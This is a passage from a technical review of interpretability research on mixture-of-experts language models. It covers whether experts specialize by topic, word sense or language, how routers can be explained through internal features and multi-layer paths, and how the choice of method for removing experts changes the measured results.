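An expert can run more often for medical tokens than for others and still process mostly non-medical tokens. Suppose it runs for 30 percent of medical tokens and 6 percent of all others. If only 2 percent of the text is medical, about 9 percent of the tokens it processes are medical. Someone who saw that expert in a log and concluded that the text was about medicine would usually be wrong. Counting how often an expert runs also doesn't show that the model needs it.

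### The first studies and their disagreement

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues examined an English-to-French translation model with 2,048 experts in one layer. For a few experts, they listed the words that received the highest gate weights. One expert's list was full of words about research and innovation. Another's had words for speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly". A third's had the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "taken a leading", where it introduces the object of a verb about importance or leadership. They concluded that experts specialize by syntax, meaning or both. The lists cover only three experts and the inputs with the highest gate weights for each, so they don't show what those experts did with other inputs.

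Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, found that the choice of experts depended much less on subject. Mistral's Mixtral model runs two of eight experts in each of its 32 layers. They ran it on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, and counted how often it used each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The proportions were nearly the same for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics exercises.

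The router did respond to the form of the text. Indentation in computer code always went to the same experts, and the word "self" in Python often did. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert:

| Next token uses the same expert | Chance | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first choice | 12.5% | 14–15% | 24–28% | 20–26% |
| As first or second choice | 46% | 45–50% | 62–67% | 45–54% |

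The ranges cover eight sources of text. These repeats also affect how to read the other counts. A thousand tokens from one document provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations, so a modest difference between two subjects may come from a few unusual documents.

Two other studies from 2024 had different results. According to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025), Xue and others found no coherent routing pattern by topic, language or task in a model called OpenMoE. Its experts favoured particular tokens, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs, and a token often went to the same experts whatever the context. The developers of OLMoE, however, reported that text from different domains used markedly different experts. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cites the OLMoE work for the finding that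 experts specialize in particular tokens.

Specialization by vocabulary and by domain can occur together, because different subjects use different words. To separate them, researchers have to vary either the words or the meaning while holding the other constant.

### The same word with different meanings

Olson and colleagues did both, in six models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer. They first took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, such as "carry" in carrying camping gear and in sound that carries over water. They asked each model to define the word in its context and compared which experts ran for the two sentences.

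Two routes share some experts by chance. If each has k experts out of N, the expected number in common is k²/N. Olson and colleagues therefore scored the overlap as

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where o is the number of experts the routes share. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical routes. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 experts, so chance gives 0.25 shared experts, and two routes with five in common score 4.75/7.75, or 0.61.

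In all six models, overlap was higher when the word kept its sense. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small, at most about 0.06 on this scale. In DeepSeek-R1, that would be less than half an expert out of eight. The difference was largest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size.

Sentences that use a word in the same sense often share other words too, so similar surroundings could explain part of this result. The second test avoids that problem by replacing one word in a fixed sentence. In "My last show was glorious!", for example, replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserves the meaning, while replacing it with "notable" changes it. In every model, replacements that preserved the meaning again produced more overlap than those that changed it. Routing therefore responds to meaning, though an observer would struggle to infer a word's sense from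 its route.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick made a similar comparison in gpt-oss-20b, using the word "apple" in everyday text and in a passage about programming. The first layer sent the word to many of the same experts in both cases, and later layers sent it to increasingly different ones. The same happened with a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts. At least for later layers, these results contradict the OpenMoE finding that context hardly matters, but they come from two examples in one model.

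### The same sentence in different languages

Bandarkar and colleagues ran parallel sentences in English and 12 other languages through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B, so the words changed but the meaning stayed the same. For each sentence, they averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens, then measured how much this average differed from the English version's.

The differences were large in the early and late layers and much smaller in the middle. This suggests that the models convert each language into a partly shared representation and then back near the end, as other researchers have found in dense models. But most languages didn't show this pattern in OLMoE, which was trained on English, and the first layer of Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts for every language.

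Languages in which a model did well on reading comprehension had middle-layer routes closer to those for English. In OLMoE, the correlation between a language's comprehension score and the distance of its routes from the English ones was between −0.80 and −0.95 in the middle layers. In GPT-OSS-20B it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. The models perform very poorly in Bambara, a West African language, and its routes stayed far from the English ones across the layers. More training text in a language could both improve comprehension and make its routes more like the English ones, so the correlation alone doesn't show that using the same experts as English improves comprehension.

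By contrast, routes for mathematics and medicine differed most from routes for general text in the middle layers, though they differed less than routes for different languages did from each other. No expert passed a strict threshold for both a subject and a language other than English. But few experts passed the threshold for either, so some of this separation would be likely even by chance.

Bandarkar and colleagues then used their counts to find middle-layer experts that ran unusually often on English mathematics problems, and raised those experts' routing scores while the model solved problems in ten other languages.

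| Model | Layers changed | Experts raised | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 | 22 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 | 12 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4–19 | 9 | 68.9% | 71.5% |

The paper's opening illustration shows accuracy in Bengali rising from 77.6 to 82.4 percent, but its detailed results for Qwen3 show a rise to only 79.6 percent. With 250 problems per language, the first gain is 12 more correct answers and the second is five. Results for single languages are also noisy. Qwen3 gained four points in Russian and lost 4.4 in Thai. The average gains are more persuasive, especially as similar changes helped with medical questions. However, Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the method separately for each model.

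Favoring the same kind of experts outside the middle layers made the models worse, as did favoring experts associated with particular languages. The counts therefore identified experts useful for a task in several languages, but didn't show that the router had made a mistake on any particular token.

### Experts that run for every subject

If a few experts handle much of the processing for all text, a search for subject specialists will overlook them. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a group, which they call a standing committee, in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU test into nine domains and ranked each layer's experts by average routing weight in each domain. Experts in the top k in more than 80 percent of the domains were candidates for the committee, and they kept the candidates with the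 best combinations of high and stable rank.

The committees had between one and five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5 percent of the routing weight. The share varied by layer, from 14 to 44 percent in OLMoE and from 14 to 67 percent in Qwen3. The top-k sets for two domains had an average overlap of about 0.87, calculated as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight that share seven experts have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains had nearly identical sets.

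This result depends heavily on where in the prompt Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the route, which by default was only at the last token. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, whether the question is about law or chemistry, so the last token's hidden state may mainly reflect that the model is about to choose a letter. If so, the same experts would run there for every subject, while others handled the subject matter earlier in the prompt. This would also explain how so few experts can receive most of the weight in models trained to spread tokens across all of them.

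To address this concern, Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, with between 12 and 66 percent of the weight. But in the 14 layers they list, only eight of the 28 committee members had also been on the MMLU committee for the same layer. About one would match by chance, so the committees share some members across datasets, but much of the membership seems to depend on the kind of text or the position in it.

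Studies that count more than the last token also find experts with a general role. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) found that one expert received most tokens in some layers of a DeepSeek model. Mixtral used its experts fairly evenly, and further training to follow instructions hardly changed its routes. Hu and colleagues compared emotion labelling, MMLU questions and school mathematics in three models, and found that general experts accounted for most of the activity in all three domains. Only a minority of experts were strongly associated with one domain. Their score for domain experts rises with how often an expert runs in a domain, so general experts can also score highly. The score is therefore informative only when compared across domains.

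### What similar routes have in common

The linear-router bound implies that tokens with similar hidden states get similar router scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether this holds for whole passages. They took 100 passages of ordinary web text and 100 of mathematical web text, averaged each passage's hidden states, and counted how often its tokens went to each expert. In the middle layers of five models, passages with more similar hidden states used the experts in more similar proportions. Passages from different collections had less similar hidden states than passages from the same collection, which could explain why earlier studies found experts that specialize in broad domains.

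But inputs with similar hidden states need not be about similar subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick collected 60 models' solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems and ran the texts through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of its routing. When two different models solved the same problem, the sets for their solutions overlapped by only about 60 percent, roughly the same as when one model solved two different problems. The sets overlapped considerably more for two solutions to the same problem by the same model. Each model's way of reasoning and writing therefore seems to affect the routing of its solutions about as much as the problem does.

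The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret by itself because the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. If a model used all its experts equally, each set would contain 80 percent of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67 percent. If each set contained half of the experts, the overlap would be 33 percent. Comparing the three kinds of pairs is more informative than looking at the absolute level.

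The experts a model uses to read a question are also of little help in predicting which ones it will use to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested the model Ling-mini on pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical while the model read the two prompts. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts could not be used to predict which.

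In an extreme case, the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The choice of experts diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question. Restricting the last two layers to 12 of their 32 experts raised the loss on prompts by less than 10 percent, but raised it substantially once the text included an answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the deeper layers were already preparing the standard opening of the model's reasoning. Removing the usual conversation format reduced the effect, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning showed nothing comparable. The MMLU results come from the ends of prompts, so this is another reason for caution about the standing committees.

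Routers also react to text that is unlike ordinary writing. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages, the router's highest probability for any expert fell on average. Such a drop might help flag unusual inputs, but scrambled text is a much easier test than a plausible question on an unfamiliar subject. Because routes depend on the text, routing records can leak information about what a user wrote.

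### Why the early studies disagreed

Researchers disagree partly because they examined different layers. Routing differs most between languages near the beginning and end of a model, and most between subjects and word senses in the middle. Jiang and colleagues examined three layers of Mixtral, two of them at the ends, where the hidden states are closest to the input or output words.

Training may also matter. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute OpenMoE's context-independent routing to insufficient training. They suggest that Mixtral's experts specialize little because they started as copies of a dense model's layers and so began alike. No controlled experiment supports either explanation.

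The number of experts limits how narrow each one can be. If Mixtral spreads its load evenly, each expert processes a quarter of all tokens, so none can handle only philosophy. In DeepSeek-R1, an even share is about 3 percent. Olson and colleagues suggest that earlier models, with 8 to 32 experts, may have been too coarse to show fine distinctions. But having more experts doesn't guarantee that they specialize by subject. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), a study of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, reports that experts receive tokens from the Pile's sources in close to the same proportions as those sources appear in the text.

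Whether an observer finds specialists may depend most on the labels used. Physics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers are all academic English and share much of their grammar and vocabulary, so a router could treat them alike and still distinguish sharply between other kinds of text. Arabic and English have almost no tokens in common, so experts that specialize in one or the other are easy to find. An expert may also respond to several narrow, unrelated things, as Lasy and colleagues argue, in which case no list of subjects will describe it well.

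## Explaining routing decisions from a model's internal features

Counts of words and subjects describe the text that reaches an expert, but the router's input is a hidden state. Three papers from 2026 look for explanations of routing in these hidden states. All three reject the idea that experts correspond to broad subjects such as biology or law, but they disagree about whether to interpret a set of features, a whole expert, or a path through several layers.

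### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents internally, such as "this word is French" or "this number is a year". Models appear to represent many more features than the hidden state has entries, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, a hidden state with two entries can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Measuring one feature with a dot product then gives an error of −0.5 whenever one of the others is active at full strength, which does little harm if the features are rarely active together. But superposition makes the individual entries polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated concepts.

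A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this. It rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here z lists how active each feature is, TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the features' directions. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. For gpt-oss-20b, the autoencoders represent 2,880 numbers using 131,072 possible features, of which 64 or 128 are active for a typical token. A person or a language model can then name a feature from the passages where it is most active.

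This method suits routers because a router's scores are linear. If we ignore normalization and reconstruction errors, an expert's score is a constant plus Σ z_f (w · d_f), where z_f is the activation of feature f, d_f is that feature's direction, and w is the expert's row of router weights. Each active feature therefore raises or lowers the score separately, and the features that raise it need not be related. For example, a row that points partly towards "bruise" and partly towards "diode" will raise the expert's score for both kinds of token.

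### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that experts usually work this way, and call the pattern superposed specialization.

Lasy and colleagues began by finding the features that matter most to each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. An expert in gpt-oss-20b runs if its score beats the fourth-highest score among the other 31 experts, and the difference between the two scores is its routing margin. If an expert scores 2.1 and the fourth-highest score among the others is 1.8, the margin is 0.3, so the expert would not have run without a feature that contributed 0.5 to the margin. They estimated these contributions from the slope of the margin, then ranked features by how much more they contributed on tokens that went to the expert than on tokens that didn't.

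They then took each expert's top 20 features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled a single domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random would fall into about 50 × (1 − 0.98^20) = 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE, so they were somewhat related but covered far more than one topic.

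The value of 1 is a very strict standard for a domain expert, because with 50 clusters, an expert in medicine might cover separate ones for drugs, anatomy and injuries. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which could split a topic that several experts share and make each expert look more mixed. However, the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Uneven clusters would lower it and bring the observed averages closer to chance.

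The model's internal features predict routing much better than the current word alone does. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers that used all the active features reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for a method that used only the current word. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found.) F1 fell to 0.19 when the classifiers used only the most active feature for each token, so routing depends on many features.

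To test explanations in words, Lasy and colleagues gave passages grouped by feature to Claude Sonnet 5 and asked it to describe when each expert runs. One expert's description covered injuries such as bruises, electronic components such as diodes, the endings of brand names, and the punctuation in code and legal citations. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then used each description to try to pick out the 15 passages, out of 100, that contained tokens routed to that expert.

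| Basis of the explanation | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Table of the expert's most frequent words | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Always answering "yes" would score 0.26, so RouterInterp's descriptions are clearly informative. But their precision on gpt-oss-20b was only about 0.47, meaning that more than half of the passages the scorer accepted contained no token routed to the expert. The method also depends on the autoencoder. In layer 16, where the autoencoder left about a fifth of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, its features predicted routing worse than the hidden state's own entries. The autoencoders also process the hidden state before the layer's attention step, while the router acts after it, so the features miss whatever attention adds.

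Lasy and colleagues give two arguments for why experts would end up this way. The first is about interference. Features for bruises and bleeding often occur together, so an expert that handled both would have to keep them distinct within the same set of neurons. Features for bruises and diodes almost never occur together, so they can share neurons with little interference. Training should therefore favour putting unrelated features in the same expert.

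The second argument is that a small batch may cover mainly one subject, so balancing the load within each batch spreads that subject across all the experts. If so, balancing over more text should make experts more coherent, as it did for languages in the Amazon testbed. The argument may not apply to OLMoE, whose developers trained it on batches of four million tokens, unless they balanced the load over smaller parts of each batch. Lasy and colleagues didn't train models to test either argument.

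### Experts as narrow specialists

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic about single experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, they argue that an expert typically performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Their first evidence concerns neurons, the hidden units inside an expert or a dense feed-forward layer. They used sparse probing, which measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to recognise a concept. For a concept such as "this token is a verb", the method finds the k neurons whose average activity differs most between verbs and other tokens, trains a classifier on those alone, and tests it on new tokens. If one neuron is enough, it may be monosemantic, whereas a concept that needs 64 is spread across many neurons.

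Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts in six dense models and six mixtures of experts. The concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, programming code and simple properties of text such as capital letters. In the mixtures, a single neuron often identified a concept nearly as well as 64 neurons did, while the dense models needed more neurons to do as well. The advantage was greater in models that run a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters.

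*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives theoretical grounds for expecting this. It shows that, in a toy model with one layer and one expert per input, an expert can give each of its features a separate dimension if it has no more features than dimensions. With enough experts, the model can avoid superposition altogether.

The comparison in full-size models has a serious problem, though, because the mixtures had far more chances to produce a high score. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best score from any layer of a dense model, but from any expert in any layer of a mixture. The table gives the number of chances for each model, calculated from its published dimensions. It also shows how many of the 5,000 sampled tokens would be available to test each probe if routing were even, given that the researchers kept a quarter for testing and gave each expert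 only the tokens routed to it.

| Model | Layers or experts to choose from | Test tokens for each |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 36 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral | 256 | 313 |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 |

If every probe were equally good and its measured score varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 36 probes would typically score about 6 points above average, and the best of 6,144 about 11. Scores based on 78 tokens also vary more than scores based on 1,250. Both effects are greatest in the sparsest models, so they could produce some of the reported trend with sparsity.

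Filtering the tokens by expert could have inflated the scores in another way. The samples were balanced between positive and negative cases before filtering. If the router then sent an expert 600 verbs and 60 other tokens, a classifier that always predicted "verb" would have an F1 score of 0.95 even with no useful neurons. Its score would also be the same with one neuron as with 64, the pattern that Herbst and colleagues take as a sign of monosemantic neurons. A better comparison would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and test it on another with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. It would also divide the dense model's layers into random groups of neurons, so that they had the same number of chances to score well.

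### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models, more than a thousand experts. For each expert, they collected the passages where its output, multiplied by the gate weight, was largest. They also used the logit lens to list the words that this output made more likely. This technique multiplies the output by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 20 of these passages to write a label of a few words, then used the label to separate ten further passages from ten that belonged to other experts.

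Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and some were very specific. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and one in OLMoE responded to the rules of role-playing games.

These scores aren't comparable with RouterInterp's, because always answering "yes" would score 0.67 in a test with ten passages of each kind. Each label was also based on and tested with only the 40 passages where the expert's output was strongest, although an expert would process about 250,000 of the study's two million tokens if OLMoE spread its load evenly. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to a wider range of passages, it scored 0.31 on OLMoE, and 19 percent of the experts' labels scored zero because they were too narrow. An expert can therefore seem specialized where its output is strongest and still process many other kinds of text.

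Herbst and colleagues used an attribution check to test whether labelled experts in OLMoE affect the output as their labels predict. They chose 30 experts and, with help from Gemini, wrote 20 test sentences for each from its label. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should run on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. They then calculated how much each expert in the layer added directly to the target word's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. It usually didn't run on sentences written for other experts.

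Ranking among the top eight is weak evidence. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and makes the target word more likely is automatically in the top eight. The labelled expert didn't run in 80 percent of the control cases, but the average expert doesn't run on 87.5 percent of tokens. The first-place rankings and how consistently the labelled experts ran on their own sentences are more convincing. The check also counts only an expert's direct contribution to the final scores, not its effects on later layers.

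### The part of the hidden state that affects routing

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) agree that single experts respond to unrelated things, but argue that sequences of experts can be interpreted. They first split the hidden state into a part that determines the router's scores and a part that does not affect them.

Each score is the dot product of the hidden state h with a row of the router's matrix R, so any change to h at right angles to all the rows leaves every score the same. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the two router rows are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). For h = (2, 1, 5), the scores are 2 and 3. Changing the third number doesn't affect either score, because both rows have a zero in that position. The visible part of h, which determines the scores, is therefore (2, 1, 0), and the blind part, which has no effect on them, is (0,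 0, 5).

In a real model, the rows point in arbitrary directions. Ye and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, R = UΣVᵀ, to find perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows. These are the columns of V, and the two parts are

h_vis = VVᵀh

h_blind = h − VVᵀh

This requires no training or adjustable settings, and R · h_blind is exactly zero. In gpt-oss-20b, at most 32 of the hidden state's 2,880 dimensions can affect the scores at a given layer, but the selected expert receives the whole hidden state.

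Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models and trained classifiers to predict each token's top-ranked expert from either the visible or the blind part. Classifiers using the visible part predicted the current layer's expert with about 99 percent accuracy, as expected. For the next layer's expert, accuracy was only about 35 percent using the visible part, compared with 65 to 75 percent using the blind part. They conclude that the signal controlling the router "rotates" from layer to layer, and that experts turn one layer's blind part into the next layer's visible part. They also found that the blind part holds most of the information about a token's language, identity and position, especially in the middle layers.

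An accuracy of 35 percent is still far above chance, which is 1 to 3 percent for models with 32 to 128 experts. The blind part also has many more dimensions, which give a classifier more inputs to use.

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that much of the apparent rotation is a regular change of coordinates. They rotated the visible parts from all the layers of a model into a common coordinate system, then fitted one linear rule to predict each layer's visible part from the previous layer's. The rule explained between 39 and 71 percent of the variance in four models, so successive routing decisions are less independent than the word "rotates" suggests. They also compared the visible part with a summary of the whole hidden state that had the same number of dimensions. The summary was easier to predict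 from layer to layer, but only 67 percent of the selected experts in OLMoE could be identified from it, compared with nearly 100 percent from the visible part. The visible part therefore holds information specific to routing.

### Paths through several layers

Choosing one of 32 experts conveys at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, too little to separate thousands of meanings. Nine such choices convey up to 45 bits, enough to distinguish about 35 trillion paths. Ye and colleagues therefore recorded the top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens that followed identical paths.

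The example groups are coherent. One contains words for exhibitions in Chinese and English, and another contains "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word "grasa" (fat). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, marked a data type in Python code or separated hours from minutes.

Some of this coherence follows from the large number of possible paths. Giving each of ten million tokens a different label takes only about 23 bits, so 45 bits is far more than enough. Tokens that match on nine choices in a row must have similar hidden states in many respects, and small groups of very similar tokens are likely to look coherent. Longer paths make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues measured an entropy of 22.2 bits for 24-layer paths in a sample of about seven million tokens, close to the roughly 22.7 bits it would have been if every path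 had been unique. A typical token therefore shared its full path with few others or none, and a path taken by only one token can't be summarised by what several tokens have in common.

A comparison by Ye and colleagues partly answers this objection. At each of nine layers, they sorted the visible parts of the hidden states into 32 clusters, then did the same for the blind parts and for the whole hidden states. For each method, they grouped tokens whose clusters matched at all nine layers, so each method could make equally fine distinctions. They took 100 groups from each method, kept those that passed an automated check for interpretability, and counted the different tokens among ten samples from each remaining group.

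| Basis for grouping | Different tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Blind part | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |

The blind part mostly grouped repeats of the same word, while the visible part grouped different words with a similar role. This shows that the visible part groups tokens more abstractly, but it doesn't show that its groups are easier to interpret, because at least 95 percent of the groups passed the check for all three methods. The evidence that actual expert paths have clear meanings is mainly examples. A stronger test would describe each path in words and check whether the description predicts which new tokens follow it, as RouterInterp does for experts.

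### Forcing tokens onto a path

In *What MoE Routing Controls* (November 2026), Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested whether routing paths affect what a model writes. They found the expert most often ranked first at each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B for a given kind of token. They then added a fixed amount to those experts' scores so that other tokens would use them too.

Forcing a colon from Python code onto the path for clock times raised the share of digits in the characters the model wrote next from 9 percent to 79 percent. Forcing it onto a random path gave 2 percent. Part of this effect comes from the model continuing what it has started. Forcing only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 21 percent, and forcing the first four raised it to 60 percent.

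Paths for subjects had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words seven times as likely as a random path did, but their probability stayed below one percent and the text hardly changed. Of nine subjects, religion and money had a strong effect, law had a weak one, and the other six had no reliable effect.

The intervention was also unusually strong, because it raised the chosen expert's gate weight to about 0.96, while a top-ranked expert normally has about 0.42. In a separate test near the normal weight, the religion experts still more than tripled the probability of religious words, though with a wide margin of error. These results link particular experts to particular outputs, but they don't show that the sequence matters, since each expert on the path might have contributed separately. Athmaram and colleagues could test this by forcing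 the same experts one layer at a time and comparing the sum of the effects with the effect of the whole path.

### Which unit is readable

The claims about neurons and about collections of features are compatible. An expert could have one monosemantic neuron for bruises and another for diodes, and the router would still send it two unrelated kinds of token. Lasy and colleagues make this distinction. The conflict is over whether a short label can describe a whole expert, and much of it arises because Herbst and colleagues studied the passages where an expert's output is largest.

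Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, argue that the neuron is a better unit of analysis than the expert. They scored every neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the gate weight, and selected the top 6.25 percent for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent. The neurons for a domain were spread over experts that also served other domains, although some experts held a disproportionate share. This would explain why routing statistics show only weak preferences for particular subjects.

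However, the format of the text accounts for much of that overlap. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text in the same category, the two shared only about 35 percent of their neurons on average. Their scores show where a model processes medical text or code, but not what any neuron contributes.

The rival geometric account fits all of these findings. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick showed that a linear router gives similar scores to similar hidden states. Tokens that share an expert or a path will therefore tend to have something in common even if the router has learned no meaningful categories. Researchers could check this by computing new paths with a random matrix in place of the trained router's, without running the model on those paths, and seeing whether they look as coherent as the original ones.

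Another experiment could distinguish between the accounts more directly by comparing one expert's outputs on ordinary tokens, including some about bruises and some about diodes. If the outputs all change the model's predictions in a similar way, the expert performs one task and should have one label. If they fall into separate groups that match the features, superposed specialization is the better description. If also knowing which experts ran in earlier layers makes the outputs much easier to predict, the path adds information that the other accounts miss. The test should give each account a description of the same length, because a long enough list of features or paths can describe almost anything.

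### Why a token was routed and what the expert did

Even a perfect explanation of the router's choice would not cover what the expert then does with the token. Herbst and colleagues measured how much each expert differs from the average for its layer, both in the tokens it receives and in the words it makes more likely. They sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and scored each difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

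| Expert in OLMoE | Tokens it receives | Words it promotes | Score for input | Score for output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Many kinds, especially in LaTeX formulas | Closing brackets | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Mostly common words such as "and" and "of" | Terms from role-playing games | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Fragments of Asian and African names | Varied word fragments | 0.18 | 0.13 |

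Someone might take expert 59 for an expert in conjunctions and prepositions if they saw only the tokens sent to it, but would take it for an expert in games if they saw only its output. Expert 60's input, by contrast, is more distinctive than its output.

Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that doesn't. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the first part has at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions at a given layer, but an expert's output can depend on all 2,048. Two tokens with identical scores go to the same experts with the same gate weights, but those experts can still produce quite different outputs for them.

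## Removing experts to test what they do

Routing counts can't show which experts a prediction depends on. To find out, researchers have to take experts away and measure what changes.

In the models tested so far, removing one expert at one layer usually changes little, and few groups of experts serve a single purpose. But a few experts are essential to nearly everything the model does.

### Zeroing an expert and barring it

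Researchers remove an expert in two main ways. They can let the router choose as usual and then set the expert's output to zero, so the token gets one fewer expert. Or they can exclude the expert from the selection, so the router picks the next-best one instead.

Zeroing an expert's output measures how much that output contributed to a prediction, while barring the router from choosing the expert measures whether the model still predicts well with a replacement. An expert can therefore look important under zeroing but dispensable under barring if another expert replaces it well.

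Either way, researchers must also decide how much weight to give the remaining experts. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a router that assigns four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and runs the top two. The table shows the gate weights after expert 1 is removed, if the model uses the original probabilities as gate weights, as OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite do. The last two columns give perplexities from *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, where every row has the same half of each layer's experts removed.

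| Method | Weight on expert 2 | Weight on expert 3 | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.30 | none | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Zero | 0.30 | none | 799 | 17.2 |
| Zero, then rescale the rest to sum to 1 | 1.00 | none | 16,073 | 258,622 |
| Bar, keep the original probabilities | 0.30 | 0.20 | 352 | 16.6 |
| Bar before the softmax | 0.50 | 0.33 | 233 | 45.2 |

Rescaling does severe damage because it makes the surviving experts' combined output much larger than in training. Even without rescaling, the less harmful method depends on the model. Barring experts before the softmax does less harm than zeroing them in OLMoE but more in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which renormalises its weights in training, perplexity rose from 8.0 to about 11 under three of the methods and to 112 when the replacement experts kept their original probabilities. A claim that some experts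 matter is therefore incomplete without the method used to remove them.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that zeroing can also cause damage unrelated to what the silenced part does, because zeros lie outside the range of values a model normally produces. The paper instead replaces a neuron's value with the one it takes on a different input. Another option is to substitute an expert's average output. When Ali and colleagues removed half of the experts, they found that no single replacement worked best across models.

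### One expert at one token

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether routing statistics gathered over a whole body of text predict which expert matters at a particular token. It tests four statistics: how often an expert runs, the average size of its output, its average gate weight when it runs, and how much its output varies.

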